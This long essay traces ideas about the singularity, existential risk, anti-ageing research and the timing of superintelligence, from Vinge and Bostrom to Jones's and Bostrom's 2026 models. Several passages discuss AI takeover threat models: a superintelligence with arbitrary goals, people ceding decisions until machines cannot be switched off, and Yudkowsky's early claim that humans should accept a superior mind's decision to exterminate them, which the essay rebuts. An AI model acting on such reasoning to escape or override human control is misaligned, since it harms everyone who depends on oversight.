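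Bostrom objected that if nothing about the world after the singularity can be known, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well. This was the objection that mattered most for his later work. He thought the machines' values would probably determine what that world was like, and that their designers would choose those values. His example was a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought intelligence would not rule out such a goal, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

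Vinge said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but now found it easier to picture a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was enormously better.

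This satisfied Hanson about knowledge but not about speed. He observed that most people would accept that technology might transform the world beyond recognition in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected it within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Vinge still relied on his analogy with evolution, arguing that thinking had sped up adaptation once and faster thinking would do so again. He was reluctant to turn the analogy into a model that economists could test, and Hanson gave up, complaining that the concept of the singularity amounted to little more than the claim that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

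Vinge did offer a useful test, which proved to be one of the better forecasts of the period. Large software projects kept failing, and he thought the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Hardware a million times as powerful would then support programs only a few times as good, and the singularity would never happen. He would bet on that outcome if programmers went on specifying every step. But if the most powerful systems became unpredictable, so that in ten or fifteen years people described them best in biological terms, the singularity was probably on its way. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field switched to programs that engineers train rather than write.

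He hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer. The deadliest case he could think of was a sudden transition during an arms race, in which two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win, took greater and greater risks in the final hours.

### Bostrom's date

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998), then a doctoral student in London, set out the case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. An early version, Bostrom (1997), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, with social skills added.

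He estimated the brain's computing power at between Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second and about 10¹⁷. The higher figure came from multiplying the number of connections in the brain by how often they signal and how much information each signal might carry. He concluded that computers would probably have enough power before 2025 and might have it by 2004. This forecast was accurate, as the fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018. He expected the software to come from researchers training large networks that learn somewhat as the brain does.

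Bostrom made a case for superintelligence by 2033, but in a postscript he gave it less than an even chance. He said that people should still take the possibility seriously. As of 2026, with seven years remaining, his caution looks a little excessive.

### From haste to caution

In 1998 Yudkowsky said in Hanson's discussion that his first loyalty was to the singularity, not to humanity. He reasoned that if some things really are good, a superior mind would be better at discovering them and more likely to act on them. If such a mind decided to exterminate people, he thought, they would accept its reason if they were clever enough to understand it. He advised programmers not to give such a machine any of their own goals.

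In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an organisation to bring about the singularity. He and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. Bostrom's park bench example shows the flaw in Yudkowsky's first view, since a mind can be excellent at working out how to get what it wants without wanting anything good. In 2001 Yudkowsky published a long design for a "Friendly AI", which took seriously the possibility that a carelessly built machine would kill everyone. He now considers everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the return on each improvement in intelligence as the main open question,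 whereas his 1996 essay had assumed an answer.

### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and a designer of some of the software the internet ran on, brought the danger to a large public. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read. Joy had assumed that thinking machines were science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, was telling him that they were a few decades away.

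One passage in the book particularly disturbed Joy. It argued that people might hand over one decision after another to machines, because the machines made better decisions, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the argument persuasive, then turned the page and learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

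Joy's article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in Wired in April 2000. He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies of the twenty-first: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. To make an atomic bomb, a country needs rare materials, secret knowledge and large factories, which other governments can watch for. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge and ordinary equipment, so a small group or even one person could misuse them. Unlike a bomb, they could also copy themselves, so the accidental release of a single virus or molecular assembler might cause a disaster.

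He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, the research that leads to them. He modelled this on the treaty against biological weapons, and he wanted inspections to enforce the new rules and scientists to swear an oath like the one doctors take. He cited Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent risk of extinction to show that others shared his concern.

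Joy's argument works best for biology, one of his three technologies. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile added one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and found that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. In 2002 a group in New York assembled working poliovirus from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. But knowledge is harder to use than Joy implied. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed completely. Joy's argument about nanotechnology relied on Drexler's assembler, which nobody has built.

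Kurzweil replied that if whole fields were given up, millions of people would die whom medicine might have saved, and that only a totalitarian world government could enforce the ban. He argued that less responsible people would carry on in secret, leaving everyone else without a defence. He preferred to ban a few narrow things, such as replicators able to survive in the wild, and to spend heavily on protection. He pointed to computer viruses, which people had learned to control without banning software. The comparison is weak because the victim of a computer virus can restore the files and install a defence afterwards, whereas an engineered disease could kill its victims before a defence existed.

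John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid thought both men were leaving out society. They noted that genetically modified food had looked unstoppable a few years earlier, until protests in Europe held it back. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point about scientists. In 1974 biologists had voluntarily halted some genetic engineering experiments, and the following year they met in California to agree on safety rules before continuing. These cases show that relinquishment is possible when there are few people to persuade or when consumers can refuse to buy, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that gives armies an advantage.

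Joy and Kurzweil agreed more than their articles suggested. In October 2005 they together protested in the New York Times against the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, comparing it to printing the design of a weapon.

### Bostrom defines existential risk

Joy had written about human extinction, mass death and the loss of human control without distinguishing them. Bostrom supplied a vocabulary in "Existential Risks", published in the Journal of Evolution and Technology in March 2002. He sorted disasters by how many people they affect and how severe they are. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal accident is personal and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. An existential disaster would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

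He divided the outcomes into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper."

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | A fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth | Nuclear war, an engineered disease, a badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | People survive but can never develop into something greater | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts technology |
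| Shriek | A posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over and arranges the world to suit itself |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and slowly loses everything of value | Competition favours minds that do nothing except compete |

Bostrom used "posthuman" to mean a society of people or their successors with far greater abilities and longer lives than anyone has now. His definition of existential disaster therefore doesn't match human extinction. If every human being died but left behind machines that went on to live splendid lives, as Moravec hoped, that would not necessarily be an existential disaster. If ten billion people lived contentedly for a million years with the technology of 2002, that would be one, of the kind Bostrom called a "crunch". Many people would call the first case a disaster and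 not the second. Although the term sounds technical, nobody can apply it without first deciding what humanity's potential is and how much it matters.

Bostrom's advice was easier to accept. People normally deal with danger by trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. No single country gains enough from reducing the risk to pay for it all, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that, for example, vaccines would arrive before the diseases they prevent. This avoids Joy's choice between banning a field and leaving it unrestricted, but somebody must know in advance which inventions will be protective.

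He summed up the aim as maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered this as a rule of thumb, not an absolute one, but it could still justify severe measures. He thought countries should be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against another state that was about to release something catastrophic.

Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, based on his list of dangers and on indirect evidence. That evidence included the doomsday argument and the absence of visible extraterrestrial civilisations, which might mean that civilisations seldom last. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he rarely makes concrete predictions.

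The original sentence gave no period, and a probability of disaster means little without one. Bostrom (2009) restated the figure as a probability for this century. Spread evenly, 25 per cent over a century is about 0.29 per cent a year. This is four times Leslie's rate, and Bostrom's figure covers more kinds of disaster. Bostrom also warned that published estimates might be too gloomy overall, because people who think the risk is small seldom write books about it. He thought even a 1 per cent chance would be reason enough to study the subject.

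### Religion in technical language

Many readers found these ideas familiar from religion. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering grew up with a religious purpose. From the ninth century, he wrote, some monks saw the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. He found the same hope in the space programme, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, whose researchers spoke of freeing the mind from the body. The following year, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* dismissed the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world's last troubles.

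Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses were written for people who felt out of place in a corrupt world. They promised that God would soon end that world, establish a new one and give the faithful purified, immortal bodies. Geraci found each of these elements in Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution in place of God and computers in place of purified bodies. He also thought the promise of salvation helped attract money and public interest to robotics.

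The likeness is real, and some of the people involved saw it before Geraci did. Vinge admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met an inner need. He noticed that Yudkowsky presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination that has served many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He added that both claims are sometimes correct, and that one can only watch what happens. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil was offering "the dreams of the ancient religions", but considered him a humane idealist and not a fanatic.

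A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In the 1940s the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory that the universe had a beginning, partly because it reminded him of Genesis, and one of the theory's founders, Georges Lemaître, was a priest. In 1965 astronomers reported radiation left over from the early universe, which supported the theory regardless of its resemblance to religion. Such a resemblance is still of some use as a warning, because people who badly want a conclusion tend to check it less carefully. An outsider should therefore give less weight to their confidence and more to evidence that anyone can examine.

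Researchers can test this suspicion, because forecasters who wanted to be saved would tend to choose dates just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, suggested in 1993 that her colleagues did so. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this against 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign of it. They did find that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. Finney had noticed much the same pattern in 1997. This suggests that many of the dates were guesses, but not that fear of death produced them.

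The comparison with a religious apocalypse fits the warnings less well than the hopes, because an apocalypse rewards the faithful and its outcome is certain. Bostrom's bangs would benefit no one, and he wrote about them because he thought people could prevent them.

### Who benefits from the fear?

More recent critics have asked whose interests these ideas serve. In January 2024 the literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper argued in the New York Times that the wealthy and educated have had "extinction panics" before, notably in the 1920s, after the First World War. He thought such panics express an elite's fear of losing its position as society changes, and that they encourage despair about ordinary politics. He did not deny that some of the dangers are real.

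The 1920s are an awkward example for this argument. In 1924 Winston Churchill, whose place in the elite was secure, wondered in print whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town. He was wrong about the size, but the atomic bomb arrived 21 years later, which shows that an anxious aristocrat can forecast well. Harper's account may explain why newspapers print such articles more in some decades than in others, but it doesn't show which of them are right.

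The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the extinction historian Émile P. Torres made a broader accusation in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They grouped seven movements under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. According to Gebru and Torres, the movements share members, funders and the goal of creating a utopia through artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, when governments and scientists tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children.

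Part of this is true. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later. Bostrom belonged to the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later inspired many longtermists. His 2002 paper includes among the crunches the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would arrive long before this could matter. In 2023 he apologised for a message he had sent to the Extropians in the mid-1990s, in which he used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people.

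Those criticised have mainly answered that the label lumps together people who disagree. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the charge by comparing it to a conspiracy theory. They pointed to a long socialist tradition of hoping to overcome human limits. Transhumanists also distinguish between a state that sterilises people and an adult who chooses a treatment. This distinction answers the charge of coercion, but not the complaint that they rank lives by intelligence, which can do harm without coercion.

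Neither a movement's history nor its resemblance to a religion can show whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for, but a system intended to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests would show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build systems for defined purposes instead. Yudkowsky, whom they criticise, also wants companies to stop building general systems, but for a different reason.

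Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, criticised the same circle in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He described an ideology of technological salvation that treats every problem as technological, suits companies that need endless growth, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. He argued that plans for cities on Mars, uploaded minds and superintelligence rest on poor science and give billionaires an excuse to neglect living people. His physical argument against cities on Mars is strong, because the soil is poisonous and the radiation severe. He also doubted that machines would soon match human intelligence, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have weakened that part of his case.

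Becker and others suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. This does not explain the earliest warnings, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no products to sell in 2002. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book calling for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would ruin the companies' plans.

The critics' claims about consequences are better supported. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, later Google's main AI laboratory, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by the Singularity Institute. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to hasten artificial general intelligence, because his writing had interested so many people in building it.

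## 2003 to 2026: longer life, extinction estimates and the choice between them

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky were turning to extinction, Aubrey de Grey was trying to persuade biologists that medicine could defeat ageing. He had worked as a computer scientist in Cambridge and taught himself biology. Most gerontologists hoped to work out how the body's ordinary chemistry causes ageing and then change that chemistry. De Grey thought this was needlessly hard and proposed instead to repair the damage the chemistry causes, as the owner of a vintage car replaces rusty parts without redesigning the engine.

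He called the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, and sorted the damage into seven types.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and nothing replaces them | Inject stem cells |
| Worn-out cells refuse to die and harm their neighbours | Kill them selectively |
| Mutations cause cancer | Remove cells' ability to rebuild their telomeres, and supply fresh stem cells every decade or so |
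| Mutations damage mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Put spare copies of their genes in the cell nucleus |
| Waste builds up inside cells | Add bacterial enzymes that digest it |
| Waste builds up between cells | Train the immune system to clear it |
| Proteins stick together and stiffen tissue | Find drugs that break the links |

De Grey argued that the list was probably complete, because biologists had not discovered a new type of damage since 1982. But a type of damage that does no harm before age 150 would not have shown up in any patient.

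### Escape velocity

The first repairs would not have to be perfect. Suppose they remove 20 years' worth of damage from a woman of 60. At 80 she has as much damage as she had at 60, but more of it is of kinds the first treatments could not reach. If researchers have better treatments by then, she gains more time to wait for the next ones. De Grey called the necessary rate of progress longevity escape velocity. Medicine reaches it when progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

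People who stayed ahead of ageing in this way would still die in accidents, so de Grey talked of lives of about 1,000 years. McCall (2006), in *Do you want to live to be 800?*, reported his view that some of the people who would live that long might already be 60.

On this argument, the speed of later progress matters more than the quality of the first treatments. Medicine has never come near the required speed. Remaining life expectancy for Americans aged 65 rose by about five years between 1965 and 2023, or roughly one month a year. Progress would have to be twelve times as fast, and stay that fast for as long as people hoped to live.

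In 2005 MIT's magazine Technology Review offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong as to be unworthy of learned debate" (quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Judge the SENS Challengers For Yourself*). De Grey's Methuselah Foundation promised half the money. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, three of the five entries met the terms. In July 2006 the five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had won. Venter wrote that the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues, had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's supporters had not made a compelling case for it either.

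Live Science reported that the magazine gave Estep's group $10,000 for its effort and that the foundation objected to any payment. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that the judges were not experts on ageing and had failed to check de Grey's replies. The result is weak evidence about whether SENS would work, because a plan can be worth debating and still fail. It also did little to improve de Grey's standing. Finkel (2010) found that he infuriated many gerontologists, and that some objected to calling him a gerontologist at all.

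Mainstream researchers have since taken up one of the seven repairs, the removal of worn-out cells. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic engineered mice so that a drug would kill these cells, and treatment from middle age lengthened median lifespan by about a quarter. The idea has done less well in people so far. In 2020 a drug designed to kill such cells in arthritic knees worked no better than a placebo.

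### Resetting old cells

By the 2020s most of the money and excitement had moved to a method that was not on de Grey's list. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging help determine which genes are active. These marks change with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state, which also removes most of the marks of age.

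A liver made of embryonic cells would not work, and mice develop tumours if their cells make the four proteins continuously. Researchers therefore tried partial reprogramming, switching the genes on only briefly in the hope of making a cell younger without changing its type.

In 2016 Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues switched the genes on for two days a week in mice with a disease that resembles very fast ageing. The animals' median lifespan rose from 18 weeks to 24. In 2020 Yuancheng Lu, David Sinclair and colleagues left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and put the other three into the eyes of mice with a form of glaucoma. The mice recovered about half the sharpness of vision they had lost.

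The result closest to ordinary ageing came from a company, Rejuvenate Bio, which gave the same three genes to normal mice aged 124 weeks. The treated mice lived for a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for the others. The company correctly reported this as a 109 per cent increase in remaining life, but counted from birth, lifespan rose from about 133 weeks to 142.5, or 7 per cent. Treating such old animals is impressive, but the treatment did not make them young again.

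In January 2026 the American drug regulator allowed Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, to begin the first human trial. Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into the eye of a patient with glaucoma or a stroke-like injury to the optic nerve, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches the genes on. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated, and doctors can look inside it. The trial mainly tests safety, and even if every patient saw better, that would not show that the method could rejuvenate a heart or a brain, or make anyone live longer.

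### The demographers' evidence

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy rose by 6.5 years on average over the three decades, and in most places it rose more slowly at the end than at the beginning. The average fell short of what they called "radical life extension", a rise of three years per decade, which is itself far less than living decades beyond the present maximum. They concluded that unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

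These figures are for particular years. Following people born in the same year can give a different answer, because they benefit from improvements that come later in their lives. In 2025 José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas forecast life expectancy by birth year for 23 rich countries. Between the people born in 1900 and those born in 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months per birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they expect it to rise by only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, and they expect none of these groups to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that few are left to prevent.

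Not all demographers agree that a limit is near. In 2023 David McCarthy and Po-Lin Wang found signs that people born between about 1910 and 1950 are dying at later ages, and that some of them may break Jeanne Calment's record of 122 years. All these forecasts are good evidence against the claim that very long lives are already on their way, but they extend past trends, so they cannot show what a drug that slowed ageing would do.

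In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 or 10. He thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026. The progress he predicted included a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150, which he called "on trend" because life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century.

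But the earlier doubling came largely from saving people who would have died young, and another doubling would require the average person to outlive Calment by 28 years. Each halving of the death rate adds about eight years to life expectancy, so raising it from 79 to 150 would take nearly nine halvings. That would leave everyone's risk of dying at about a five-hundredth of its present level, which in practice would require the risk to stop rising with age.

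Other forecasts are as bold. In the late 2000s Kurzweil said that escape velocity was about 15 years away, and in 2024 he said it would come in the early 2030s. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. Only Kurzweil's first deadline has passed, and that forecast was wrong. Amodei's forecast will be awkward to check because nobody now alive can turn 150 before the late 2050s, but death rates among people in their eighties would show long before then whether he was right.

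### Estimates of extinction

The companies that promise longer lives are building machines that many of their own researchers think could kill everyone. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They randomly split the respondents into groups and asked each group slightly different questions.

| Question: how likely is it that … | Median | Mean |
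|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes either of these? | 10% | 19% |
| future AI advances cause either of these within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which everyone might survive. About 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, and they were experts in building AI, not in forecasting.

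The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a few years ahead, and 80 experts on various dangers. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Months of argument among the participants did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

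Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the pace of progress. This is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates of the danger, although forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics may still have judged the risk of extinction correctly.

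The form of the answer affects estimates even more. The institute also asked members of the public about extinction caused by AI, and their median answer was 2 per cent. When it gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Many people who say "2 per cent" seem to mean only that something is unlikely.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged the models of the time low-risk. Spread evenly, that is over 1 per cent a year, about 15 times the rate Leslie suggested in 1996 and some 200 times the superforecasters' rate. Hubinger knows far more than the superforecasters about how AI models behave, but people who think the danger is large are also more likely to choose his kind of work. No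 record of past extinctions can settle the disagreement, so anyone weighing longer lives against extinction has to work with probabilities from well below 1 per cent to well above 10.

### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for settling space quickly. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

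He concluded that utilitarians should nevertheless care about safety almost to the exclusion of speed. The galaxies will last billions of years. If their resources are usable for a billion years, waiting ten million would waste only 1 per cent of them, whereas extinction would waste all of them. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

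This comparison assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the delay. If the background risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year, about a century of waiting would cancel the percentage point gained. Bostrom's principle still holds, because a utilitarian should also count the risk of waiting, but in practice it supports delays of years or decades, not millions of years.

Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who, like Narveson, cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. If those people could expect ordinary lifespans, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which is terrible but comparable to other large disasters. If some of them could live long enough to enjoy the future, they would have much more to lose from extinction, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died. Bostrom wrote that such a utilitarian would have to balance the danger of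 a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age, but he did not calculate where the balance lay.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made such a calculation twenty years later. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years, T, to use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a risk δ of extinction each year. Consumption per person grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Society should choose the T that makes

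e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c, and being dead is worth zero. One more year of AI risks losing u(c) with probability δ, and gains growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so for them the figure is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need money less. If the AI produces 10 per cent annual growth at a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side, growth divided by risk, is 10. Society should therefore use the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

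How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as income rises, which economists measure by a number called γ. Each doubling of income is worth as much as the last when γ is 1, and half as much when γ is 2.

| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right-hand side is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones admitted that he had made up both risks for illustration. The model can't help society decide unless somebody knows the risk to within a factor of two, and the surveys differ by far more than that.

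His most useful result is that it matters whether people get higher incomes or longer lives in return. With γ at 2, a year at today's American consumption is worth 6 units, and no income can raise that above 7. The value of adding more years has no such limit. A single gamble, with each year counting equally, shows how large the difference is.

| Prize if everyone survives | Value compared with today | Largest risk worth taking |
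|---|---|---|
| Income doubles | 6.5/6 | 8% |
| Income becomes infinite | 7/6 | 14% |
| Remaining life doubles | 2 | 50% |
| Remaining life becomes ten times as long | 10 | 90% |

A person with a comfortable income should therefore refuse to risk much for more money, but might risk a great deal for a longer life. Jones found that this held even when he gave a lot of weight to the future. He explained that longer life and extinction are both measured in years of life, so longer life can directly compensate for the risk of extinction.

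Poorer people have more to gain from income as well. With γ at 1, someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average values a year of life at only about two years' consumption. That person should accept the AI even at a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, a risk the average American should refuse. They can't both get their choice, because everybody faces the same risk.

Besides choosing whether to use the AI, people can spend money on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper of his on how much to spend. Americans act as though a life were worth about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years' consumption.

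### Bostrom's surgery

In February 2026 Bostrom returned to the question he had left open in 2003. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. He compared building it to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. He considered only the interests of people now alive and left those of future generations for another paper.

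His first model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. Without it, he supposed, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives them 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

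This holds for any risk up to 97 per cent. The result is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent. The result also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. Someone who gives each year 3 per cent less weight than the one before would accept a risk of up to about 44 per cent.

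Bostrom doubted that many people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He allowed for this in later versions by making extra years gradually less valuable.

In his second model, researchers can wait and make the machine safer first. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the present yearly risk of death (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

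t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Each year of waiting means that about 2.5 per cent of people die before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as it improves everyone else's chances by more than that.

| Risk today | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
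| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 69% |

The last column is more alarming than the waiting times. In the bottom row, people wait 31 years and then launch a machine that is more likely than not to kill everyone, because research is too slow to make waiting longer worthwhile. The second and third rows suggest that speeding up safety research is a better policy than either haste or delay, since it lets people launch more than five years earlier at about a sixth of the risk.

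Bostrom expected progress to be fastest once researchers could study the finished system, so he suggested moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause might drive the work into secret military projects or become permanent. He also wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

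Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, read the paper less cautiously. He introduced it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the words "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### The people left out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking, was dismayed. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that Bostrom had helped to found longtermism and had now left out the future generations it is about. Bostrom could answer that he was only working out what one moral view implied, but Häggström held him responsible for choosing to publish that part first.

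The omission changes the results a great deal. A 97 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same effect on average lifespan as the certain death of a random 97 per cent of people, so the first model treats them as equally bad. Parfit thought that the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone mattered most. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the future of humanity on a slim chance of living for ever. If success meant living 1,400 years instead of 40, a chance of 1 in 35 would have been enough to justify the gamble on that reasoning.

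Bostrom replied in the same discussion that he regarded this as one view that deserved some weight, not as the whole of morality. He pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

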